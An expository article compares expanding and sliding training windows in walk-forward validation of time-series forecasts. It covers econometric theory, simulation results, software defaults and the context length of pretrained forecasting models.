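# Expanding and sliding training windows in out-of-sample tests of time-series forecasts

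## How walk-forward validation works with each kind of window

Walk-forward validation tests a forecasting method on historical data. The forecaster picks a date in the past, fits the method to data up to that date, forecasts what came next and compares the forecast with what happened. The forecaster then moves the date forward and repeats these steps until the data run out. The average error shows how well the method would have done and, if the future resembles the past, roughly how well it will do. Economists use walk-forward validation to test models of inflation and interest rates, retailers use it to test demand forecasts, and traders use it to test strategies.

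At each step, the forecaster must choose how much past data to use for fitting. An expanding window runs from a fixed start to the current date, so it grows as the test proceeds. A sliding window holds only the most recent w observations and drops the oldest whenever a new one is added. The choice affects the forecasts and therefore what their average error measures.

### Why shuffled splits mislead

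The usual test in machine learning is k-fold cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the observations, splits them into k groups, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this until each group has been the test set. This uses the data efficiently, since every observation serves for both training and testing.

Shuffling observations into training and test sets also assumes that they are independent, which they usually aren't in a time series. Monday's temperature resembles Sunday's and Tuesday's. If Sunday and Tuesday land in the training set and Monday in the test set, the model only has to interpolate between two known values. Someone forecasting Monday's temperature on Sunday night wouldn't have Tuesday's, so the measured error is lower than the error to expect in real forecasting.

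*Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, adds two more objections to random splits. A random split can leave a whole pattern out of the training data. If all the Sundays land in the test set, for example, the model has no basis for forecasting a Sunday. Random splits also leave gaps in the series, which some methods cannot handle. Exponential smoothing, for instance, goes through the data from beginning to end, updating a weighted average as it goes.

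Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2022) showed that ordinary k-fold cross-validation, which shuffles the data, can still be used when a model predicts each value only from a fixed number of preceding values of the same series, a common set-up in machine learning. The model must capture the dependence in the data well enough to leave uncorrelated errors. An analyst can check this with a Ljung-Box test, a standard test for correlation between successive errors. If correlation remains, the shuffled test understates the true error. Shuffling may therefore be the better use of scarce data when the series is short and the model is decent. But the result holds only if the process stays stable over time, and the dispute about training windows is mostly about processes that change.

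### The procedure step by step

Walk-forward validation keeps the data in order. It goes like this:

1. Choose the first forecast origin, meaning the last date whose data the forecaster may use for the first forecast.
2. Fit the method on the training window that ends at the origin.
3. Forecast the value h periods after the origin. The number h is the horizon.
4. Score the forecast against the outcome, most often by squaring the difference.
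5. Advance the origin by one period, or by several.
6. Refit on the new training window, forecast and score again, and carry on until no outcomes remain.
7. Average the squared errors. The result is the mean squared forecast error, or MSFE.

A fold is one training set together with the test observations that follow it. The evaluation period is the range of forecast dates whose errors go into the average. It is a separate choice from the training window, although people often confuse the two.

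This example uses a series of 12 observations, with the first origin at observation 6, a one-period horizon and a sliding window of length 6.

| Fold | Origin | Expanding window trains on | Sliding window trains on | Both test on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 1–6 | 1–6 | 7 |
| 2 | 7 | 1–7 | 2–7 | 8 |
| 3 | 8 | 1–8 | 3–8 | 9 |
| 4 | 9 | 1–9 | 4–9 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 1–10 | 5–10 | 11 |
| 6 | 11 | 1–11 | 6–11 | 12 |

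The first fold is the same under both schemes, but the training sets differ after that. By the last fold, the expanding window holds 11 observations, while the sliding window still holds 6. Both schemes use the same test dates, so any difference between the two averages comes only from the training data.

A longer horizon reduces the number of folds. With h = 3, the last usable origin is observation 9, which leaves four folds. In general, a series of N observations with first origin R yields N − h − R + 1 folds if the origin moves one period at a time. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) describes a way to offset some of this loss. With 25 observations and forecasts up to three periods ahead, eight origins would normally run from 15 to 22. Running them from 17 to 24 instead gives every fit two more observations, but the number of forecasts then varies by horizon, with eight at one period ahead,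 seven at two and six at three.

The first origin is hard to choose because an early one leaves the first folds with little training data and a late one leaves few errors to average. Hansen and Timmermann (2012) pointed out that test results depend on where the analyst splits the sample and that no guidance existed on choosing the split. An analyst who tries several split points and reports the best result can therefore easily find a difference that isn't there.

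Published designs usually move the origin by more than one period. Singh, Ogunfunmi and Das (2026), in *Yield Curve Forecasting using Machine Learning and Econometrics*, ran both kinds of window on daily US Treasury yields from 1977 to 2024. Their sliding window held 1,044 business days, about four years, and their expanding window started at the same length. At each origin they re-estimated the model, forecast the next 15 business days, and then moved the origin forward by 5. Most days therefore fall into three test periods, and the errors from neighbouring folds are far from independent. They also averaged the root mean squared errors of the individual folds, which gives a very bad fold less weight than it would have in the root of one pooled MSFE.

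Every calculation that uses the data should happen inside the walk-forward loop. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns against normalising, smoothing or decomposing the whole series before splitting it, because each of these carries information from the test dates into the training set. This leak is easy to miss because walk-forward validation legitimately moves data from the test set to the training set at every step.

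### Fitting once, and the names of the schemes

A forecaster can also skip the refitting. West and McCracken (1995), in *Regression-Based Tests of Predictive Ability*, set out three schemes that have become standard in econometrics. They use data up to period R for the first forecast and make P forecasts in all.

- The recursive scheme estimates the coefficients on periods 1 to R, then 1 to R + 1, and so on. This is the expanding window.
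- The rolling scheme estimates them on periods 1 to R, then 2 to R + 1, always with R observations. This is the sliding window.
- The fixed scheme estimates them once, on periods 1 to R, and keeps them for all P forecasts.

Forecasts under the fixed scheme still use new data. Suppose a model predicts the next value as some coefficient times the current value. In the 12-observation case, the fixed scheme estimates the coefficient only once, on observations 1 to 6, but the forecast at origin 9 multiplies that coefficient by observation 9. The documentation of Nixtla, a company that makes forecasting software, gives an example using a neural network that takes 200 values as input. The program trains the network once, feeds it the actual values from 200 to 399 to predict 400 to 499, and then repeats the prediction step further along the series.

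The terms for walk-forward validation and its windows vary between fields. Econometricians call the expanding window a recursive scheme and the sliding window a rolling scheme, and they call the procedure pseudo-out-of-sample forecasting. Traders call it backtesting or walk-forward testing, and often call the expanding version "anchored". In machine learning it is called time-series cross-validation, and people who work on data streams call it prequential evaluation or interleaved-test-then-train.

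The most confusing term is "rolling". In the forecasting literature, a rolling origin is any origin that moves, whether the window expands or slides, while a rolling window is one that slides. Not all sources follow this usage. The Python library skforecast uses "rolling origin" for a training set of fixed size. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasts, uses an expanding window but describes its tests under the heading "Rolling window evaluation". Readers therefore have to check the training dates to know which window a study used.

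### Tashman's design choices

Much of the forecasting literature's vocabulary for these tests comes from *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* (Tashman, 2000). Tashman complained that researchers had paid attention to which series and error measures to use but had never formally analysed how to run the test itself, which made studies hard to replicate or compare.

A test can use a fixed origin or a rolling one. With a fixed origin, the forecaster splits the series once and forecasts everything after the split. This is quick, and forecasting competitions do it because the organisers can keep the test data secret. But a single series yields only one forecast at each horizon, and the result may reflect whatever happened just after the split, such as a Christmas season. Svetunkov notes that one outlier or shift in level can let a poor model beat a more appropriate one.

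When the forecast origin moves, the forecaster must either update or recalibrate the model. Updating means applying the old coefficients to new data, as in West and McCracken's fixed scheme, while recalibrating means estimating the coefficients again. The choice between an expanding and a sliding window matters only with recalibration, because both windows start with the same training set and so give the same coefficients until the model is recalibrated.

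For individual series, Tashman recommended rolling origins, recalibrated coefficients and more than one test period. These recommendations don't determine whether the training window should expand or slide. *The cost of ensembling* reports that most practitioners favour an expanding window, especially for short series. The choice matters less for methods such as exponential smoothing, which already gives distant observations very little weight, so dropping them changes little.

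The advice to recalibrate has held up less well than the advice to move the origin, at least for accuracy. In *On the retraining frequency of global forecasting models*, Zanotti (2025) varied how often ten machine-learning models were retrained, from after every new observation to never. Each model was trained on all the series of a dataset at once. The data were 28,298 series of daily Walmart sales, each for one product in one store, and weekly sales of 15,053 products from online sellers. Less frequent retraining kept the accuracy and required less computation. Spiliotis and Petropoulos (2024), whose work Zanotti extends, had found much the same for exponential smoothing models fitted to one series at a time, so the result does not seem to depend on having datasets so large that another week adds little. A comparison of windows still needs refitting, because the less often the forecaster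 refits, the fewer opportunities there are for the two windows to produce different models.

### What the software does by default

Common tools disagree about the default, so an analyst who never thinks about the window gets whichever one the programmer preferred.

In Python, scikit-learn's *TimeSeriesSplit* produces expanding windows by default. Setting `max_train_size`, which is otherwise unset, makes the window slide once the training set reaches that size. The expanding column in the table above corresponds to six splits with a test size of 1, and adding `max_train_size=6` produces the sliding column. With the default five splits and no specified test size, a series of 12 observations gives a first training set of only two.

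The function `tsCV` in Rob Hyndman's R package forecast also uses an expanding window unless the user sets the `window` argument. The documentation gives the example `window = 30`, which produces a sliding window of 30 observations. The `initial` argument excludes the start of the series from testing. It defaults to zero, so the first forecast origins come very early, and some of the first errors may be missing because the method could not run on so little data.

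In the R package caret, by contrast, the function `createTimeSlices` uses a sliding window by default (`fixedWindow = TRUE`). Debian's test file for version 7.0-1, *test_data_spliting.R*, shows the default call on eight observations with an initial window of five, which gives the training sets 1–5, 2–6 and 3–7. An analyst who moves from forecast to caret and keeps the defaults switches from an expanding window to a sliding one, perhaps without noticing. The Python library sktime has a separate class for each type of window, so the user has to pick one.

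### When outcomes become known late

The procedure so far assumes that each outcome is available on its date, but data often arrive later. Singh and colleagues recount a criticism that an earlier study of bond returns used macroeconomic figures that were not yet available at the time of the forecast. Figures for April, for example, may come out as much as two months later. Shorter delays matter too. A one-day-ahead model that relies on summary statistics for the whole day can't be run until midnight, so for staff who work from nine to five it is in effect a same-day model.

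The remedy is to leave a gap, equal in length to the delay, between the training data and the test period. In scikit-learn's example with 12 observations and a test size of 2, the first fold trains on observations 1 to 6 and tests on 7 and 8. With `gap=2`, it still tests on 7 and 8 but trains only on 1 to 4.

A gap may be necessary even when every figure is published on time. Suppose a model learns from pairs of one day's data and the return over the next 20 days. On any given day, the returns in the previous 19 pairs are still incomplete, so the forecaster has to leave those pairs out. With a horizon of h periods, the gap is h − 1 pairs. Without the gap, the model trains on part of the return it is supposed to forecast, which makes the measured error too low.

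A gap between the training and test data removes a small share of the observations in an expanding window. A sliding window can keep its full length by starting earlier, but then all its data are older.

### Squared bias and estimation variance

A very simple forecast is enough to show why the length of the window matters. Suppose each observation equals a mean plus independent noise with variance s², and the forecast is the plain average of the last n observations. Suppose also that the mean shifted by an amount d, once and for good, when v of those n observations were still to come. So n − v observations in the window come from before the shift and v come from after it. (Such a lasting, abrupt change is a structural break.)

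The old observations pull the average towards the old mean. They make up a share (n − v)/n of the window, and each is off by d, so the forecast misses the new mean by d(n − v)/n on average. This is the bias. The average also carries the noise of the n observations that went into it, and the variance of an average of n independent values is s²/n. This is the estimation variance. Finally, the outcome has noise of its own, with variance s², which no method can forecast. Future noise is independent of past noise, so the three parts simply add up:

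MSFE = s² + d²((n − v)/n)² + s²/n

Take away the unavoidable s² and what remains is the excess error:

excess error = d²((n − v)/n)² + s²/n

The two windows differ only in these two terms, the squared bias and the estimation variance. Extending the window further back always lowers the variance, though each additional observation lowers it by less than the one before. If the mean never changed, d is zero, so the squared bias is zero and more data is always better. If the mean did change, extending the window past the break raises the share of outdated observations, which increases the squared bias.

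For an expanding window, n is the number of observations so far. The window keeps every observation from before the break, and new data can only reduce their share of the sample. For a sliding window, n is fixed at w. Old observations drop out one by one, and the bias is gone w periods after the break, but the estimation variance stays at s²/w however long the series becomes. A gap in the training data delays new observations under either scheme.

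In a regression with k coefficients, the estimation variance is roughly k times as large as it is for an average, so a short window adds more error. Correlated noise also changes the second term, and a trend requires a different first term.

### Estimating an error and choosing a method

People use walk-forward validation either to estimate the size of forecast errors or to choose among methods. A retailer who sets safety stocks needs to know how large the errors will be for the final model, which is fitted at the end of the sample and used for real forecasts, so the level of the MSFE has to be right. An analyst choosing among several methods needs only their ranking. If all the methods are scored on the same dates, each MSFE includes the same unavoidable noise s², which cancels when the analyst subtracts one MSFE from another. Any other distortion that affects all the methods equally also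 cancels.

Distortions in a test rarely affect all the methods being compared equally. Under an expanding window, the early folds train on fewer observations than the final model will have, which tends to raise the average error (the learning-curve bias). This bias is larger for a method with many coefficients than for a simple one, so it can change the ranking of the methods as well as their measured errors. If the forecaster will fit the final model on the full history, a sliding-window test evaluates a procedure that won't be used. *Greykite* (2022), which describes LinkedIn's forecasting library, recommends the window that best mimics deployment, with test periods as long as the horizon the user needs.

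Using the same dates to choose a method and to estimate its future error can bias the estimate. An analyst who tries twenty methods and keeps the one with the lowest average error has probably kept one that did well on those dates partly by chance, so its average is too low as an estimate of future error. The usual precaution is to choose the method on the earlier part of the evaluation period and estimate its error on later dates that were not used in the choice.

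## The case for training on all past data

The first argument for an expanding window is that dropping old data only makes the forecast noisier if the mean has never shifted. For independent observations with variance s², the average of 100 observations has a variance of 0.01s², while the average of the latest 20 has a variance of 0.05s².

### Efficiency when parameters are stable

Clark and McCracken (2004), in *Improving Forecast Accuracy by Combining Recursive and Rolling Forecasts*, proved this for linear regressions estimated by least squares. They took the squared errors under an expanding window, subtracted those under a sliding window, and worked out the average of the summed difference in large samples. If the parameters never change and the noise variance is constant, the forecast made at origin t contributes about

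ks²(1/t − 1/w)

to that sum, where k is the number of coefficients and w the length of the sliding window. The window cannot be longer than the history, so w is at most t and the contribution is never positive. The expanding window therefore has the lower expected error unless the sliding window also holds all the data. In their words, without a break "the recursive scheme is always best". This holds for every window length and every evaluation period, but it is a statement about the average over many possible histories. A sliding window can still win in any one of them.

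They measured this loss in 1,000 simulated datasets of 200 observations each, with constant parameters and a noise variance of 1. The series to be forecast depended on its own previous value and on the previous value of a second variable. The coefficient on its own previous value was 0.9 in one version, which made the series persistent, and 0.3 in the other. The forecasting model had the correct form, with three coefficients to estimate, and the first forecast came after 100 observations. The table gives the percentage by which a sliding window raised the average MSFE above that of the expanding window.

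| Process | Window length | 20 forecasts | 100 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less persistent | 20 | 15.2 | 17.0 |
| Less persistent | 40 | 5.2 | 6.2 |
| Persistent | 20 | 20.2 | 21.5 |
| Persistent | 40 | 6.6 | 7.8 |

The loss grows with the number of forecasts because the expanding window keeps gaining observations. Percentages of the MSFE also understate the difference in the error a forecaster can control, since most of the MSFE is unavoidable noise. In the persistent process with 20 forecasts, the expanding window had an MSFE of 1.029, so its excess error was about 0.03. The 20-observation window had an excess error of about 0.24, eight times as much. The rough rule ks²/n gives 0.03 and 0.15, so it works well for the expanding window but underestimates the excess error of the much shorter one.

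Clark and McCracken also tested a cautious rule for dropping data, which used the full history until a statistical test signalled a break and then only the data after the estimated break. In the persistent process with 20 forecasts, this rule raised the MSFE by 3.3 percent. The process had no breaks, so the whole increase came from false alarms.

An analyst with one real series may not see the expanding window's advantage, especially if the evaluation period is short. In the less persistent process, the 40-observation window beat the expanding window in 27.1 percent of the runs when the comparison used 20 forecasts, and in 4.5 percent when it used 100.

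### Replaying what forecasters do

The second argument is that a test should imitate real forecasting, and many forecasters train on all their past data. Clark and McCracken observe that macroeconomists usually estimate their models on all available data, while researchers in finance tend to use sliding windows. They suggest the reason may be the length of the series. Forty years of quarterly GDP growth is only 160 observations, and a ten-year window would discard three quarters of them. Someone with decades of daily prices can discard old data and still have plenty left.

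If a forecaster re-estimates on the full history, the expanding window reproduces the model they would have used at each past date. The model from its last fold is also very close to the final model. With 160 quarterly observations and a one-quarter horizon, the last fold trains on 159 observations, one fewer than the final model.

Li (2026), in *The Impossible Trinity of Time-Series Validation*, describes walk-forward validation as a rehearsal of deployment and says the rehearsal should include tuning. For example, a forecaster who uses the data to choose the number of lags should choose it again at each forecast origin, using only the data available then.

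By the same logic, a trading desk that refits its model on the latest four years should test it on four-year windows.

### Scoring a model by its accumulated errors

Statisticians came to the expanding window while looking for a way to choose between models. Some proposed judging each model by how well it would have forecast the data, one observation at a time. Dawid (1984), in *Present Position and Potential Developments*, called this the prequential approach, from "predictive" and "sequential". It amounts to walk-forward validation with an expanding window and a one-period horizon, and it selects the model with the best total score. *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* traces related ideas to Hjorth's "forward validation" in 1982 and to Rissanen in 1984.

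In cross-validation, but not in sequential scoring, two observations can each help to forecast the other. *Prequential Analysis* identifies this as an indirect source of over-optimism.

The approach is closely linked to probability theory, and the link depends on keeping all the data. For example, a model might assume that coin tosses are independent with an unknown chance of heads, and initially treat every value of that chance from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n tosses with h heads, the model's probability of heads on the next toss is (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the tosses come out heads, heads, tails, the model gives these outcomes probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4, whose product is 1/12. This is also the model's probability for the whole sequence, which Bayesians call the marginal likelihood and use as their standard measure of the evidence for a model. The order heads, tails, heads gives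 the same product, 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/12.

If each forecast uses only the latest toss, the first sequence scores 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and the second scores 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. The same tosses get different scores in a different order, although order carries no information under this model. The sliding window therefore scores a forecasting method that uses the model but discards earlier tosses, not the model itself.

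Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules*, set out why the total score should find the right model. They allow any proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives a forecaster the best expected score for stating the true probabilities. Suppose one of the candidates is the true model. Its lead over a rival is then the sum of two parts:

- The expected advantage at each step, which is never negative. If the rival's forecasts stay different enough from the true ones, this part grows roughly in proportion to the number of observations n.
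- Luck, which averages zero. Under reasonable conditions it grows hardly faster than the square root of n.

The expected advantage eventually outgrows the luck, so with probability one the true model takes the lead and keeps it.

### Why needless coefficients lose

Predictive least squares, Rissanen's version for regressions, sums the squared one-step-ahead errors, so it equals the MSFE of an expanding window multiplied by the number of forecasts.

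The criterion penalizes complexity implicitly. After i observations, a coefficient that the model doesn't need adds about s²/i to the expected squared error of the next forecast. Over n forecasts, this adds up to roughly s² ln(n). The Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a common rule for choosing models from their fit to the full sample, has a penalty for each coefficient that is also proportional to ln(n). Wei (1992), in *On Predictive Least Squares Principles*, made the connection exact by splitting the accumulated error into a term for fit and a term for complexity. Wei also proved that predictive least squares and BIC agree in large samples for ergodic models, whose long-run averages converge to fixed values, and gave conditions under which the criterion eventually selects the true model.

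Estimating a coefficient adds far more error under a sliding window of fixed length. Suppose scoring starts after 60 observations and runs to observation 1,000. A needless coefficient adds about 2.8s² to the total squared error under an expanding window. Under a 60-observation sliding window, it adds s²/60 at each of 940 forecasts, or about 15.7s² in total. A useful predictor adds the same estimation error, so to be worth including, it must lower the squared error by an average of more than 0.003s² per forecast under the expanding window and more than 0.017s² under the sliding one. As the series grows, the first threshold falls towards zero and the second stays the same. So if the parameters are stable, a test with an expanding window can eventually detect an effect of any size, while a test with a sliding window will keep rejecting small ones.

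Ing (2007) points out in *Accumulated prediction errors, information criteria and optimal forecasting for autoregressive time series* that proving the criterion finds the true model requires assuming that the true model is among the candidates, which is hard to justify in practice.

The other caveat concerns the first origin. Most of the penalty for a needless coefficient builds up in the early forecasts, when there is little data, and these are the forecasts that practical tests leave out. For autoregressions, which predict a series from its own past values, Ing linked the starting point to the penalty weight of an information criterion. If δ is the share of the sample that precedes the first scored forecast, the matching weight per coefficient is

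1 + ln(1/δ)/(1 − δ)

Starting at a tenth of the sample gives a weight of about 3.6, and starting halfway gives 2.4. With 1,000 observations, the weight in BIC is 6.9. The more lenient Akaike information criterion (AIC) has a weight of 2. As long as δ stays fixed, a longer series doesn't raise the weight, so the test's probability of choosing a model with too many coefficients doesn't fall to zero. Kilian and Inoue (2003), in *On the Selection of Forecasting Models*, reached the same conclusion about the usual practice of ranking models by simulated out-of-sample errors. They found that an information criterion, under suitable conditions, does settle on the best candidate.

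A lenient penalty can help when the true process depends on infinitely many past values, because no candidate is exactly right and a larger model may forecast better. Ing showed that in such cases the model chosen by AIC comes to forecast as accurately as the best candidate, while the model chosen by BIC may not. Still, the theory that supports comparing models by their accumulated errors from an expanding window also supports fitting each model once to the full sample and applying an information criterion.

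### A limit on training and testing

Li argues, without relying on a model, that a good test should train every fold on as much of the sample as possible, because the final model will train on all of it. The test should also evaluate forecasts on as much of the sample as possible, so that the average covers many outcomes. These two aims conflict when training data must come before test data.

Call the smallest training share a, meaning the size of the smallest training set divided by the sample size T. Call the tested share b, the fraction of the sample that appears in some test set. Then a + b cannot exceed 1, for the following reason:

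1. Let p be the earliest observation that any fold tests.
2. All tested observations lie between p and T, so there are at most T − p + 1 of them.
3. The fold that tests p can train only on observations before p, and there are p − 1 of those.
4. The smallest training set is no larger than that fold's, so it has at most p − 1 observations.
5. Adding the two limits gives (T − p + 1) + (p − 1) = T. Dividing by T gives a + b ≤ 1.

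Five-fold cross-validation exceeds the limit, with a = 0.8 and b = 1, only because it trains on observations that come after the ones it tests on.

An expanding window that tests every observation after the first origin reaches the limit. In the earlier example with 12 observations and a first origin at observation 6, the smallest training set holds half the sample and the test sets cover the other half. Li proves that no scheme that preserves time order can increase one of these shares without reducing the other.

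This is limited support for the expanding window, because the sliding window in that example has the same two shares, as does a single split that trains on observations 1 to 6 and tests on the rest. The expanding window does have a larger average training set, with 8.5 observations, or 71 percent of the sample, compared with 6, or 50 percent, for the other two. The difference is larger when testing starts early. If the first fold trains on 20 percent of the sample and many small folds follow, the expanding window trains on about 60 percent on average, while the sliding window stays at 20 percent. Li shows that, for a given tested share divided into equal blocks, no scheme that respects time order has a higher average than the expanding window.

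### The objection that old data may mislead

Observations from a different era can bias the forecast. This objection weakens some arguments for training on all past data more than others, because only some of them assume stable parameters.

The efficiency argument assumes constant parameters throughout. The theorem that the expanding window is always best covers only the case without a break, and the simulations in the table held parameters constant by design. If a shift is small enough, the longer window still forecasts better, because the old data reduce variance more than they add bias, but Clark and McCracken derive shorter optimal windows for larger shifts.

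The results on accumulated errors differ in whether they assume a stable process. The identity between the total score and the probability of the whole series is arithmetic, so it holds for any data. Dawid and Musio's result requires the true model to be among the candidates, but that model may include parameters that change over time. A forecaster who believes the world changes could therefore model the change and still train on all past data. The agreement with BIC requires a stable process. Kilian and Inoue show that when there is a structural change that none of the models allows for, both simulated forecasts and information criteria may pick a model that forecasts worse than the best one available.

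Li's limit and the comparison of average training sets depend only on counting, so they hold however the series changes, but we can no longer assume that a larger training set is better. To draw conclusions about how training size biases the measured error, Li also assumes stationarity, meaning that the statistical properties of the series stay the same over time. Li accepts that a framework built on this assumption can't measure the value of a sliding window's robustness to drift.

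An expanding window can be realistic even when the relationships in the data change over time. If a central bank re-estimates its model on all past data, an expanding window reproduces the bank's forecasts, including any errors that outdated observations caused. It is therefore the right way to test the bank's procedure, even if the bank would do better with a shorter history.

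## The case for a training window of fixed length

A forecaster who suspects that old data are misleading could look for the date when the process changed and drop everything before it. A sliding window of length w makes this search unnecessary, because outdated observations drop out within w periods of the change even if nobody noticed it.

### Dropping old data without dating the change

Attempts to find and date breaks often fail. Clark and McCracken derived a formula for the best window after a single break and tested it on simulated data. When they used the true date of the break, the formula worked about as well with an estimated break size as with the true size. When they had to estimate the date too, the forecasts got worse. They call identifying and dating breaks "the primary difficulty".

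Economic relationships may change gradually rather than at a single date. Giacomini and White (2003), in *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, list ordinary reasons why economic data keep changing: statistical agencies redefine variables, the agencies' budgets and staff change, and trading laws and technology change. They think it plausible that the relationships forecasters rely on differ somewhat from those of last year and more from those of twenty years ago. They recommend estimators with a finite memory in such conditions.

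Retraining on a fixed schedule can also work better than retraining whenever a detector signals a change. *When to Retrain* (2026) compared the two. After an abrupt change in synthetic data, accuracy was 70.3 percent with scheduled retraining and 61.4 percent with ADWIN, a standard detector. After gradual change, the figures were 71.2 and 55.2 percent. The detector was slightly more accurate when regimes recurred every 1,000 steps, though that difference may be due to chance. The experiment tested when to retrain rather than how much data to keep, but the detectors had the same weakness, since they can't help until they have detected a change.

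A sliding window does not protect forecasts from a sudden change until the change has passed out of the window. *SynForecast* (2026) generated monthly series of 144 observations, each in two versions that differed only by a sudden shift in level. NHITS, a neural network that took only the last 18 observations as input, was strongly affected by shifts within those 18 months and almost unaffected by earlier ones. Exponential smoothing fitted to the whole history lost only a little accuracy when the shift was at least six months old, and it lost far less than the network when the shift was exactly six months old. A method that gives recent data more weight can therefore adapt faster than one that relies on old data dropping out of the window.

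### What it costs to discard data

If the mean never changes, forecasting with the average of a sliding window of w observations, instead of all t available, raises the mean squared forecast error (MSFE) by s²(1/w − 1/t), where s² is the variance of the observations. The table compares cutting ten years of daily data to the latest year with cutting 25 years of quarterly data to the latest five.

| | Daily series | Quarterly series |
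|---|---|---|
| Observations available (t) | 2,500 | 100 |
| Window length (w) | 250 | 20 |
| Share of data discarded | 90% | 80% |
| Added error, one coefficient | 0.0036s² | 0.04s² |
| Added error, five coefficients | about 0.018s² | about 0.2s² |
| Shift in the mean that repays the cost | 0.12s | 0.4s |

The daily forecaster discards a larger share of the data, but this adds only about a tenth as much error, because the first few hundred observations remove most of the estimation variance. The last row is for a series whose mean shifted once, by d, halfway through. The expanding window then has a squared bias of d²/4, so the sliding window forecasts better if d is more than twice the square root of the added error. In the daily series, a shift of about an eighth of a standard deviation is enough.

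These numbers support Clark and McCracken's guess that finance favours sliding windows, and macroeconomics expanding ones, because financial series are longer. Faster change in finance seems a weaker explanation. Clark and McCracken note that both kinds of series are known to undergo structural change, and Giacomini and White argue that changes in measurement affect macroeconomic figures more than the prices of well-defined commodities. If the choice of window depended on the amount of change, macroeconomists would have at least as much reason as financial economists to use sliding windows.

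The error added by a shorter window depends on the number of observations, not the field. A financial researcher who forecasts monthly returns from the latest 60 of 600 months adds about 0.015s² to the expected squared error for each coefficient, four times as much as in the daily example. Returns are also so hard to predict that small increases in error matter. Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, developed a procedure that beat every fixed window they tried on US industry portfolios but lowered the squared error by only 4.9 percent compared with always forecasting zero. Estimating ten coefficients on 250 observations instead of 2,500 would raise the squared error by about 3.6 percent.

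Capponi and colleagues argue that forecasters should choose the window and the model together. They prove an upper bound on prediction error that has three parts: error from the model's inability to fit the true relationship, error from estimating the model on limited data, and error from using data from outdated conditions. A more complex model reduces the first part but increases the second. A longer window reduces the second but increases the third. A short window therefore works best with a simple model.

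### Judging the method instead of the model

Forecasters have to estimate a model's coefficients, using a particular procedure and a particular stretch of data. Giacomini and White (2006) built a framework for comparing forecasts around this fact. They evaluate the whole forecasting method, which includes the model, the estimation procedure and the training window.

The earlier theory, which they associate with West (1996), compared models at the coefficient values that their estimates would approach with unlimited data. Under that comparison no model can forecast better than a correct one, because the true conditional mean has the lowest expected squared error. Unnecessary coefficients don't worsen the forecasts either. Suppose a small model is correct and a larger one adds ten irrelevant predictors. With unlimited data the ten extra coefficients would all be zero, so both models would give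 the same forecasts and tie. On real data, the larger model would still give worse forecasts.

Giacomini and White ask whether two forecasting methods, each using the coefficients it has estimated, have the same expected loss given what the forecaster knows when making the forecast. If they do, the forecaster cannot tell from that information which method will do better next time.

McCracken (2019), in a paper also called *Tests of Conditional Predictive Ability*, uses an example that shows how a correct model can lose. The series is a constant mean m plus noise. One forecaster always predicts zero, which is wrong unless m is zero. The other uses the correct model and estimates the mean from the last w observations. If the noise is independent, the excess errors are:

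- m² for the zero forecast, which has bias but no estimation variance
- s²/w for the estimated mean, which has estimation variance but no bias

The correct model therefore forecasts less accurately than the zero forecast whenever w is less than s²/m². For a share that returns 0.04 percent a day on average, or about 10 percent a year, with a daily standard deviation of 1 percent, the break-even point is 625 trading days, or two and a half years. With a one-year window, the excess error is 0.0016s² for the zero forecast and 0.004s² for the correct model. A comparison at the true coefficient values would favour the correct model, even though the zero forecast would be more accurate for a user with a year of data.

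Giacomini and White's theory requires estimation error to persist, so it sets a maximum window length, which rules out expanding windows. Under an expanding window, the estimates approach their limits as the data accumulate, so the test evaluates a more precise method at the end than at the start. A sliding window keeps the precision constant, so every fold tests the same method. McCracken questions how reliable Giacomini and White's test is in practice, but that is a separate issue from what a test should evaluate.

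The principle doesn't make the sliding window the better forecasting method, though. In the share example, a forecaster who trained on all 2,500 days would have an excess error of 0.0004s² and beat the zero forecast. McCracken notes that Timmermann and Zhu (2017) have extended the theory from sliding windows to expanding ones.

### The cost of refitting

Refitting on w observations takes about the same time at every origin, while refitting on all past data takes longer as the series grows. If the origin moves one day at a time from day 250 to day 2,499, a program with an expanding window processes about 3.1 million observations, and one with a 250-day window processes about 560,000. *DriftGuard* (2026), which describes a system for supply-chain forecasting, treats the amount of computation as proportional to window length when choosing among windows of 30 to 180 days. The difference in time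 matters for large machine-learning models but hardly matters for linear regression, since a program can update the regression estimates with each new observation without going back over the old ones.

Retraining less often can save as much without discarding any data. In Zanotti's tests on retail sales, moving from weekly to monthly retraining often cut computing time by about 75 percent, and never retraining cut it by about 90 percent. For a retailer the size of Walmart, Zanotti estimated that forecasting from daily data would cost about $750,000 with weekly retraining and $250,000 with none. Forecasts of the range of possible sales, which retailers need for safety stocks, worsened more than forecasts of a single value, but by at most 5 or 6 percent. A follow-up, *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025), found that less frequent retraining did not make the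 forecasts less stable and sometimes made them more stable.

Zanotti used expanding windows and attributes the results to stable demand. When demand is stable, old models and old data both remain useful, so saving computation is by itself a weak reason to use a short window. A forecaster who expects change has to retrain more often, so the computation saved on each refit matters more.

### How much history pretrained models need

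Some recent forecasting models are large neural networks that their developers have already trained on many series. The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) explains that such a model forecasts a new series from the history the user supplies, without re-estimating the model's coefficients. The length of this history, known as the context length, acts much like the length of a training window, because it determines how old the data behind a forecast can be. It also has a maximum. For Google's TimesFM-3, the maximum is 15,360 observations in the software that Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026) used for *Foundation or Formula?*, so on a longer series even a user who wants to use all the history gets a sliding window.

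A short context can increase forecast error. Sikder and Pillutla (2026), in *What a Forecasting Leaderboard Can Establish*, ran four pretrained models on 70 forecasting tasks, first with the history length in the benchmark's reference code and then with only the last 512 observations. This raised the error by 15.3 percent for TimesFM-2.5 and Toto and by 6.2 percent for Moirai-2.0, but had no clear effect on Chronos-Bolt. Public leaderboards don't record how much history each model received, so some of the differences they show may come from context length.

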